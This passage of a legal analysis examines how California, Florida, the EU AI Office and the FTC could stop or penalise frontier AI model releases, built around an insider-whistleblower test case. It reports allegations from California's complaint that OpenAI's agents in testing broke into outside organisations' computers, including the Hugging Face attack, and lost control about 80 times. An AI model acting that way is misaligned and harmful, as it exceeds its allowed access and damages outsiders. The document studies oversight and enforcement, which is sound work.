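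The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning helps the state argue that the danger is continuing and that OpenAI could have foreseen it, but the employees were giving a general opinion about AI development, not describing a particular test or decision. An employee who could describe one ignored alarm in the weeks before the attack would give the state better evidence.

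#### What the state wants, and OpenAI's response

The state is asking for an injunction against the alleged practices, abatement of the nuisance, restitution, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits made from the violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be

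80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Misleading statements could lead to far larger penalties, because courts may count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation.

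None of these requests would necessarily take a model off the market. An injunction that matched the allegations would restrict testing, for example by forbidding certain experiments until OpenAI could isolate and monitor the agents. That would be a conditional halt on parts of model development. The allegations give a judge much less reason to restrict ChatGPT, because the state acknowledges that OpenAI's released models have safeguards.

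OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The fact that other labs share the problem is not a legal defence, though OpenAI could use it to argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards.

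A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it, so OpenAI's formal response may not come until mid-December or later. The company also has 30 days to try to move the case to federal court, but it would need a federal issue because the state's claims rest on California law. News coverage through late November mentions neither such a move nor a state request for a preliminary injunction that would restrict OpenAI while the case is pending. On 22 November Bonta told readers of his newsletter that he had sued to hold OpenAI accountable, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

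#### A private suit under the same law

Parties other than the Attorney General can also use the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before he sued, a group of nonprofits published Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and they rely heavily on the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk.

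Private plaintiffs must also show that the practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing that it diverted staff and resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits might meet the requirement. They cannot collect civil penalties. If they succeed, an insider whose warning the Attorney General ignored might find another party willing to sue, although SB 53's special protection does not cover a disclosure to a nonprofit.

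### The 2025 agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. OpenAI therefore needed him to agree not to oppose its October 2025 restructuring, and he obtained safety commitments in return. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks that relays a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

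That committee, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

On paper, this power to stop a release is stronger than what SB 53 offers, but the committee holds it, not the Attorney General. If OpenAI abolished the committee, hid test results from it or ignored its order, he could use his powers over charities or ask a court to enforce the agreement. He would have a much weaker case if the committee looked at an alarming result and approved the release anyway. The power to halt is also limited to releases, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from models in testing.

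In a request published by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to check whether the foundation is keeping its commitments and overseeing the business independently. The agreement also creates another kind of breach for an OpenAI employee to report, such as managers withholding a test from the committee.

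The agreement binds only OpenAI. Bonta had leverage because the restructuring involved charitable assets. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not develop from a charity, so they never needed that kind of permission from him.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act and on common law, which is law made through judges' decisions. The suit concerns a product already in use, ChatGPT, which Florida contends OpenAI released without knowing whether it was safe. It also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state wants penalties, damages and orders changing how the company behaves, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. A Florida ruling that the release itself was unfair would help an authority trying to stop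 a launch more directly than a ruling on OpenAI's testing would.

### The likely defences

A developer could argue that an injunction violates its right to free speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and an order against publishing a model's weights would raise a serious constitutional question. The argument is weaker against California's present suit, because breaking into another company's computers and running an experiment without adequate isolation are conduct, not speech. OpenAI's public assurances about safety are speech, but the constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim under the Unfair Competition Law over Nike's statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. OpenAI's descriptions of how it tests its models look similar, since they too could reassure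 customers about how the company makes its product.

A developer could object that the nuisance statute is too vague, because a law written in 1872 gives it little idea of how securely it must isolate an AI agent. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly from concern that nuisance law could otherwise apply to almost any product. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims, as the lead paint case shows, and in *Acuna* the state's highest court rejected a vagueness challenge to a nuisance injunction against members of a street gang. A judge can also write a precise order under a broad statute. It would be harder for the state to show that the known intrusions, which reached particular organisations, are part of a wider threat to a considerable number of people, as the claim requires.

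Developers may also argue that judges lack the expertise to supervise AI research. California courts sometimes decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to do a regulator's job or settle a complex policy question. This argument is usually strongest when a specialist agency can act. California has no agency that approves tests of frontier models, so a judge who declined would leave the matter to the companies. The court could appoint its own expert or an outside monitor. It would also need less expertise to enforce a safeguard the company had already promised than to devise one.

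OpenAI could also argue that its recent changes leave no continuing practice for a court to stop. It says it has been building more isolated testing environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring, and it briefly paused some training in September. If those changes work, a judge might agree. The state would answer that similar intrusions came to light after the Hugging Face attack and that the company could reverse voluntary changes at any time. Penalties for past violations would remain available either way.

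### The test case under the older laws

With ten days until the launch in the test case, the Attorney General could realistically ask for a temporary restraining order. His best claim would combine SB 53, which requires the company to follow its framework, with the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge stop a company that "proposes" to do something unlawful. He would argue that the release would violate SB 53 because the framework bars it. He could also argue that the published framework would mislead the public if the company ignored it.

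He would need a sworn statement from the employee because there are no documents. That would probably end the employee's anonymity, since only a few people would have known about the test. SB 53's confidentiality rule for hotline callers would no longer help after the initial review, and a company facing an emergency order would want to know who was accusing it. The state could ask the judge to seal the name, but colleagues might still recognise the account.

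The company would respond with its own experts' statements that the test was flawed and an estimate of what a delay would cost. The judge would have to decide between the two sides in a day or two. If the framework's wording is clear, a temporary order holding the release until a fuller hearing seems plausible, because the company would lose a few weeks of sales while the public might avoid a serious cyberattack. If the framework lets managers overrule a test, the state would have to rely mainly on a nuisance claim. It would then need to show, from one employee's description of a result, that harm to a considerable number of people was likely, and the request would probably fail.

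In version B, the company already uses the model for its own research, in breach of its framework. The same combination of laws applies, and the present-tense "engages" covers ongoing conduct. The company could argue that an order to stop using the model changes the existing situation, so an appeal should suspend the order. The state would say that the order only forbids further violations. The suit against OpenAI also concerns models that OpenAI had not released, but agents running on those models had attacked outsiders, whereas the employee in version B cannot yet point to anyone outside the company whom the model has harmed.

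## What the EU AI Office can investigate and order

The European Commission can act on an insider's warning without first asking a judge. Its AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose AI models, can demand documents and test a model, and the Commission can try to keep the model off the EU market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stanciuc, by early December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, which are the mildest of these powers.

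### The steps from a report to a fine

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. National regulators can ask it to act but can't take over the case.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider report | A suspected breach of the Act | The insider | AI Office confirms receipt within 7 working days |
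| Expert alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | A majority of the scientific panel | None |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs information to judge compliance | Commission | Set in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Documents are insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk | AI Office, after consulting member states' representatives | Set in each request for access; none for finishing |
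| Request for measures (Article 93) | Depends on the measure | Commission | None |
| Company's right to be heard (Article 94) | The Commission plans a measure | Commission | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

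Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that lawmakers meant the Commission to use in escalating order, starting with requests for documents. The AI Act makes only parts of that order compulsory, so the Commission can sometimes skip a step when an insider reports something urgent.

### How an insider reaches the AI Office

The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. The office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's name. Contractors, shareholders and board members can use the tool as well as employees, so it could be open to an outside red-teamer whom SB 53 leaves unprotected.

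The office should tell the insider within 14 working days whether it has the power to handle the case, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). It should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These reply deadlines do not oblige it to investigate.

The Commission has two other channels, one for companies that build on another company's model and one for complaints about certain AI systems. Both require submitters to give a name (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, 2026).

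Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. It bans retaliation against people, including former workers, who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. It also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, which helps someone who reports before a launch. But unlike SB 53, it does not protect someone who warns about a danger that involves no breach of law.

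The directive also works through member states' laws and courts, so an engineer in San Francisco whom an American company dismissed for reporting to the Commission would struggle to use it. SB 53's special protection does not cover such reports either, so the engineer would have to rely mainly on anonymity.

That anonymity could weaken if the case moved towards a fine. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, the company receives redacted copies of the documents cited in the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file on confidential terms. People who volunteer documents for such a case agree to this access, although the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances to protect whoever supplied it. If only four people at the company received a test report, managers may be able to work out who disclosed it.

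### The scientific panel's alert

An insider's warning carries more weight if independent experts share the concern. The Commission has recruited 60 such experts to a panel that advises on the Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

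"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and one detailed account from an employee might meet it. But the panel's rules, on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. If the panel needs more evidence, it can ask the Commission to demand documents from the company.

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, sounds firmer because it describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't make an optional power mandatory. The AI Office can also investigate without an alert.

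### Demanding documents and testing the model

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of each request and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission could give a company only a few days in an urgent case. A short deadline is easier to justify if an insider can name a specific test, its date and the managers who saw the result.

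The Commission has no power to search a model provider's offices or interview its staff. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Orrick, contrasts this with the Commission's powers over large online platforms. Lawmakers added inspections in July 2026, but only for AI systems, not the underlying models. The Commission therefore depends on what the company chooses to write down and send, and an insider may be the only person who can tell it that something is missing.

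The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. Under Article 92, as published by the European Commission, it can do this to check compliance only after finding the documents it requested insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks by evaluating a model in the systemic-risk category, without requesting documents first. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that qualify it for that category, so a report about a dangerous capability in a frontier model could lead directly to testing.

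The Commission can require the company to switch off any logging of what the testers do. This helps protect an insider, because managers who could watch the tests might guess what someone had reported. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to this power in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It argued that logs are essential to security and that the Commission should seek access to a model only as a last resort. The final rules kept the power over logging, to the extent the evaluation needs it.

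The Commission can appoint outside experts after checking whether they have had contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications, which saves time. CCIA Europe warned that appointing panel members could compromise impartiality, because the panel also raises alerts. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

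### The three requests in Article 93

Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lets the Commission make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate":

- Under 93(1)(a), it can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- Under 93(1)(b), it can ask for mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.
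- Under 93(1)(c), it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

#### Why 93(1)(a) leaves out Article 55

Article 53 deals with technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 contains the duties that an insider is most likely to see a company breach. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

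Lawmakers may have left out Article 55 on purpose. An official can check most of the duties in Articles 53 and 54 against a list, but deciding whether a company has reduced a risk far enough takes judgement. On this view, the Commission must test the model before it overrules the company's judgement, and Article 93(1)(b) provides for that.

This explanation does not fit all of Article 55, because establishing that a provider never reported an incident does not require testing its model. The omission could therefore be a drafting mistake, especially since Article 91 covers documents under Article 55 and companies that build on a model can complain about breaches of Article 55. But lawmakers left Article 93 unchanged when they rewrote dozens of provisions in July 2026.

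If an insider reports that a company skipped a required evaluation, the Commission can't use Article 93(1)(a) to make the company run it. It can fine the company for breaching Article 55, or run its own evaluation and then ask for mitigation.

#### What triggers a withdrawal or recall

Read literally, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to request a recall than to request mitigation measures. The Commission can request mitigation under Article 93(1)(b) only if an evaluation has raised concerns. A recall request under Article 93(1)(c) only has to be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to every request under Article 93(1).

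A provider would argue that lawmakers meant 93(1)(c) as a last resort for when one of the other two requests has failed. The Commission would reply that lawmakers wrote a condition into 93(1)(b) and could have repeated it in 93(1)(c). The Commission's literal reading seems stronger, but EU law would still require it to give reasons and to choose the least restrictive measure that would work. A recall without any Commission testing would probably survive in court only if the Commission had other strong evidence, such as the company's own test results, and an insider can tell it which results to ask for.

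### Whether a "request" binds the company

The wording of the Act gives a company some grounds for treating a request under Article 93 as one it can refuse. Under Articles 91 and 92, the provider "shall" supply what the Commission asks for, but Article 93 has no such sentence. The amended rules on AI systems use the word "order" rather than "request".

However, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93", which would make little sense if compliance were optional. The Commission's own description in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* is mixed, referring to "requiring" mitigation but "requesting" a withdrawal or recall.

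A request is probably binding, because a company can be fined just for ignoring one. If it is binding, the company can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, but would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

The Commission would still have no way to carry out the request itself, because it can't switch off a model on a company's servers. It also seems unable to charge the provider for each day of refusal. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when explaining how to set the amount, but the sentence that grants the power to penalize providers covers only fines.

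The company normally has a right to respond before the Commission makes a request. Article 94 gives it the rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, the EU's general law on enforcing product rules. These include at least ten working days to comment. In an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards.

### How a promise becomes binding

Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, for example by limiting who can use the model, the Commission can make the commitment binding under Article 93(3) and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

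Such a deal can come faster than a contested request, and it avoids the argument over whether a request is binding. But the Commission may rely on the company's own account when it accepts the offer, so its procedural rules allow it to reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments, if the company's information was incomplete or misleading, or if the risk changes significantly. An employee who knows that the company hid a test result during the dialogue can give the Commission a reason to reopen the case.

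It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but the company offered the commitment. The equivalent rules for AI systems expressly allow fines for broken commitments.

### Interim measures before an evaluation ends

An evaluation could take months, and the AI Act's chapter on models does not mention temporary orders in the meantime. The Commission gave itself the power to issue them in the procedural rules it adopted in July 2026. Article 5(3) of those rules resembles Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but differs in some important ways.

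| | Digital Services Act | AI Act procedural rules |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | The act itself | Rules that the Commission adopted under the AI Act |
| Timing | During formal proceedings | Before formal proceedings open |
| Urgent risk | Serious damage to users | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers |
| Evidence | A *prima facie* infringement | A *prima facie* infringement |
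| Duration | A fixed period, which the Commission can renew | Not stated |

The rules don't require the Commission to begin an evaluation before it orders a model off the market. But it must identify both a risk and an apparent breach of the Act, and an insider's account of a dangerous capability may not show a breach.

A case under the Digital Services Act shows how quickly such a power can work. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, before the Commission issued an order. TikTok later promised to withdraw the programme permanently, and in August the Commission made that promise binding.

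#### Whether the power is lawful

The Commission's draft, published in March 2026, already contained the interim-measures clause, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the clause, arguing that rules for implementing a law can't create powers the law itself lacks, and that lawmakers had allowed interim measures only for AI systems. It also warned that pulling a model could disrupt the many products other companies have built on it. If the clause had to stay, CCIA Europe wanted it to include a right to be heard and require proof of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final clause does neither, though a company could still rely on its general right to be heard under Article 94.

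The objection is serious, because the AI Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and an order that blocks a product is hard to describe as either. The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), a competition case in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the regulation it was enforcing didn't mention them, because otherwise its final decision might come too late to matter. But that regulation let the Commission order companies to end an infringement, whereas Article 93 of the AI Act only lets it "request" measures. The court also required that interim measures be temporary and that the company keep its right to be heard.

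A company would have to obey an interim order while it challenged the Commission's power in court, because EU decisions apply until a court suspends or annuls them. The consequences of disobeying are less certain because the list of offences in Article 101 does not mention interim measures. The Commission could fine the company for the underlying breach, or pair the order with a request under Article 93(1)(c) so that refusal would itself be an offence.

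### Stronger powers over the company's own products

When one company makes both a model and the AI system built around it, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises the system too. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 make the office the only authority for most such systems (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and the courts.

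The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems, the kind of regulator that removes unsafe products from shops. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and question staff on site. If someone obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The office can also order a company to keep documents, which would be useful if an insider feared managers were about to delete a test record.

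If the office finds a breach, it must issue a non-compliance decision and, where relevant, order the company to comply within a reasonable period. Under the market surveillance regulation, it can also require a company to stop supplying, withdraw or recall a product. Before restricting a system, the office must notify the authority of each country affected. It can also fine the company and charge a daily penalty until the company complies.

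An insider worried about a frontier model will have difficulty finding a breach. The Act's demanding safety requirements for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and education. The amendments postponed these requirements until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot mainly has to avoid a list of banned practices and tell people when they are dealing with AI. A chatbot that can plan a cyberattack may break neither rule. The office's strongest powers therefore enforce rules that barely address catastrophic risk, and it has only the weaker powers of Article 93 to enforce the duty to reduce such risks.

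An order against a company's chatbot might leave the underlying model available to other businesses that build on it. To stop both the chatbot and other businesses' access to the model, the Commission would probably need to combine an order under the rules for AI systems with a request under Article 93.

### What refusal costs

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion,

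0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The maximum fine is €600 million, since that is more than the flat amount of €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the flat amount matters only to smaller companies. For any company above that turnover, the maximum equals about 11 days of sales, compared with at most 17.5 hours of sales for a single violation of SB 53.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made. The March draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe wanted four weeks, and the final rules set the period at 21 days. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten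 years plus any time spent in court.

The daily penalty for AI systems works differently because it grows until the company complies. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover. For the same company,

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €2.7 million a day.

These payments would reach €600 million only after 219 days of non-compliance. Even so, a company deciding whether to keep a product online would face a new charge each day. With a single fine, the Commission has to start another case if the company still refuses to comply.

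### Where and when the Act applies

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But a withdrawal or recall covers only that market. An American company could comply by blocking European customers and keep selling the model elsewhere. A mitigation request may have wider effects, because a company that retrains a model to refuse certain instructions may prefer to run one version worldwide.

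Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. Few of today's leading models are that old, but a company might present a new release as an update to an old model to claim the extra two years.

### The test case in the EU

The employee in the test case can use the whistleblower tool anonymously on the first day. The office would have to treat the report as an emergency, because the normal timetable is too slow. Ten days contain at most eight working days, so confirmation of receipt could arrive just before the launch and the office's answer on whether it can handle the case after it.

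The Commission would then need to identify an apparent breach. According to Quinn Emanuel, a company's duties under Article 55 apply as soon as its model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. This model met them during training, so the duties applied before launch. If managers set aside a failed test without a good reason, the Commission could argue that the company hasn't properly assessed or reduced a risk. The company would reply that it did assess the risk and found the test unreliable, and that Article 55 doesn't say what result should stop a release.

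That reply is weaker if the company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a company promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable under its own published criteria. The code is voluntary, so breaking that promise isn't automatically a breach of the Act, but a broken promise would help the Commission show that the company had failed to meet its own standard.

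The Commission could send an information request on the second or third day, asking for the test record within 48 hours. If the record supported the employee, the Commission could order the company to keep the model off the EU market and hear its objections afterwards. Officials have never used this power, and they would know that a court might strike it down. They seem more likely to warn the company that an order was coming and hope it backed down quickly, as TikTok did. The company might then postpone the European launch and release the model in the United States on schedule.

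If the launch went ahead in Europe, the AI Office could rerun the test. A result that confirmed the employee's account would probably amount to "serious and substantiated concern", and the Commission could then ask for new safeguards under Article 93(1)(b) or a withdrawal under Article 93(1)(c). If the company refused, it would risk a fine.

In version B, the company keeps the model for its own research. The Commission would have nothing to withdraw or recall, and the company would argue that the Act's research exemption covers everything it is doing.

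## What the Federal Trade Commission and product-safety agencies can order

The FTC could ask a federal judge to stop the launch throughout the United States, whereas the European Commission could at most keep the model out of Europe. The law the FTC enforces covers almost every kind of business but doesn't mention AI, so the agency would have to show that the release was unfair to consumers or deceived them. The federal regulators of consumer products, medical devices and securities also have strong powers, but those powers mostly don't cover general-purpose models.

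### When a release is unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under a test that Congress wrote into the act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
2. consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves
3. benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

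The words "likely to cause" help an insider who reports a danger before anyone is hurt. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a case about a hotel group whose weak security let hackers steal guests' card details, a federal appeals court observed that conduct can be unfair before it causes actual injury.

The second condition is easy to meet when a model attacks people who never chose to use it. The injured people don't have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the appeals court that covers California held an online cheque-writing service liable after fraudsters used it to draw cheques on other people's accounts, because the service had done too little to check who owned the accounts.

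Weighing the benefits would be the hardest part. A frontier model may help millions of people with their work, and the company would argue that this outweighs a harm that hasn't happened. The FTC's best reply would be that the public would lose only a few weeks of those benefits if the company can release the same model later with better safeguards.

Deception is often simpler to prove. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

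In the test case, the misleading claim would be the promise in the company's published framework. The promise is public, but only an insider can tell the FTC that a model crossed the stopping threshold and managers are releasing it anyway. The company might answer that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and have never read its safety framework. But the FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, and it has brought deception cases over broken privacy promises for more than two decades, even though few people read privacy policies either. A business that connects a model to its own systems may also care a good deal about how the developer tested it.

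A promise that the company meant to keep isn't deceptive merely because the company later breaks it. The FTC would have a stronger deception case if managers left the promise on the website after overruling the test. Even then, the company could cure the deception by withdrawing the promise, and still launch on schedule, as it could under California's Unfair Competition Law. To stop the release for longer, the FTC would probably need to show unfairness.

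### The FTC's tools, from fastest to slowest

| Tool | Likely timing | Who decides | Effect on the model | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | Answers in weeks or months | FTC | None | FTC asks a federal court to enforce it |
| Temporary or preliminary injunction | Days or weeks after the FTC sues | Federal judge | Can hold back a release or suspend a service | Contempt of court |
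| Consent order | When the company agrees, usually long after the conduct | FTC and the company | Whatever they agree | Civil penalties |
| Administrative order after a trial | Often more than a year after the complaint | FTC, subject to review by an appeals court | Can forbid a practice or impose conditions on it | Civil penalties |

#### Demands for documents and testimony

A civil investigative demand is the FTC's form of subpoena, and it can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company that receives one has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a district court to enforce the demand, and the company owes no penalty in the meantime.

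The FTC can also send a demand to someone it couldn't sue. For example, the FTC Act generally doesn't cover genuine nonprofits, but a nonprofit that tests models for a developer must still answer a demand. If an insider knows that an outside evaluator has a copy of the test record, telling the FTC gives it another way to get the record.

#### An injunction under Section 13(b)

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC seek a preliminary injunction against a company that is violating the law or is "about to violate" it. The judge weighs the interests on each side and considers how likely the FTC is to win. The agency doesn't have to post a bond, but the injunction lapses unless the agency issues an administrative complaint within a period the judge sets, which can't exceed 20 days.

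Courts have read the words "about to violate" strictly. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a case against a drug company because the alleged misconduct had ended about five years earlier. The FTC had to allege a violation that was under way or impending, and the possibility that the company would do something similar again was not enough. An insider who knows the launch date can give the FTC the basis it lacked in that case for alleging an impending violation. The FTC would find it harder to get an injunction over an incident such as the Hugging Face attack if the developer had since changed how it runs its tests.

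The FTC has mostly used this power against frauds and mergers. It has never publicly used it to hold back a frontier model.

#### Orders by agreement or after a trial

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, which the company accepts without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before making it final. These orders commonly last 20 years. A company can agree to terms that the FTC might struggle to win at trial, so a consent order can include an outside monitor, regular testing or a ban on a product.

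If the company won't settle, the FTC holds the administrative trial described earlier. The resulting order can cover more than the violation the agency proved. Since the 1950s the Supreme Court has let the FTC "fence in" an offender by also forbidding practices reasonably related to the violation. A company that misled customers about one test might have to let outsiders check its later tests.

An order must be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because a judge couldn't tell what would count as disobeying it. An order to test AI models "safely" would probably fail for the same reason. An order forbidding the developer from running hacking tests on any machine connected to the internet would be much easier to defend.

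### Why a first breach usually carries no civil penalty

Section 5 lets the FTC order a company to stop, but doesn't provide a penalty for the original breach. Civil penalties generally apply when a company violates an FTC order or formal rule. They can also apply when a company knowingly does something the FTC has found unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. No FTC rule covers the release of frontier models.

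Some other statutes the FTC enforces do carry penalties for a first offence. The diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million in 2022 for breaking a children's privacy law. It also had to delete the algorithms it had built with the children's data.

After a final order, each violation can cost up to $53,088, at the rate set in January 2025, and each day of continuing disobedience counts separately. A year of defiance could therefore cost

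365 × $53,088 ≈ $19.4 million.

That is nearly nine times the equivalent figure for disobeying an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, but still small for a large developer. The total could be much higher if a court counted each misled customer as a violation.

Until 2021 the FTC could also threaten a company with a large repayment on a first offence, because courts had for decades read Section 13(b) as letting them order the return of money along with an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) allows only injunctions and set aside a $1.27 billion order against a payday lender. The FTC can still seek refunds for consumers under another section, but usually only after it has won an administrative order and shown that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

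*AMG* left the power to stop a release intact. But it made an FTC investigation less costly for a company that expects to settle.

### When the FTC has banned or deleted an AI system

The FTC has made companies delete models and stop using AI systems, in each case long after the conduct began.

| | Everalbum | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|
| System | Face recognition trained on users' photos | Face recognition used to spot suspected shoplifters |
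| Main legal ground | Deception | Unfairness |
| Conduct | Training from September 2017 to August 2019 | Use in shops from 2012 to 2020 |
| Order | Delete the models and algorithms built with users' photos | No such surveillance for five years; delete the images and the models built from them |
| Delay | Final order in May 2021, 21 months after the last training | Settlement in December 2023, more than three years after use ended |

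Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to destroy its face recognition models within 90 days of the final order. It had closed the app the previous summer, but without the order it could have kept selling the technology to other businesses.

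Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had installed its system in hundreds of shops without properly testing its accuracy. Because of false matches, employees followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft. If the chain uses such technology after the ban, it must meet strict conditions and must stop if it can't control the risks to consumers. This requirement to stop is the closest the FTC has come to the stopping rules in a frontier developer's safety framework.

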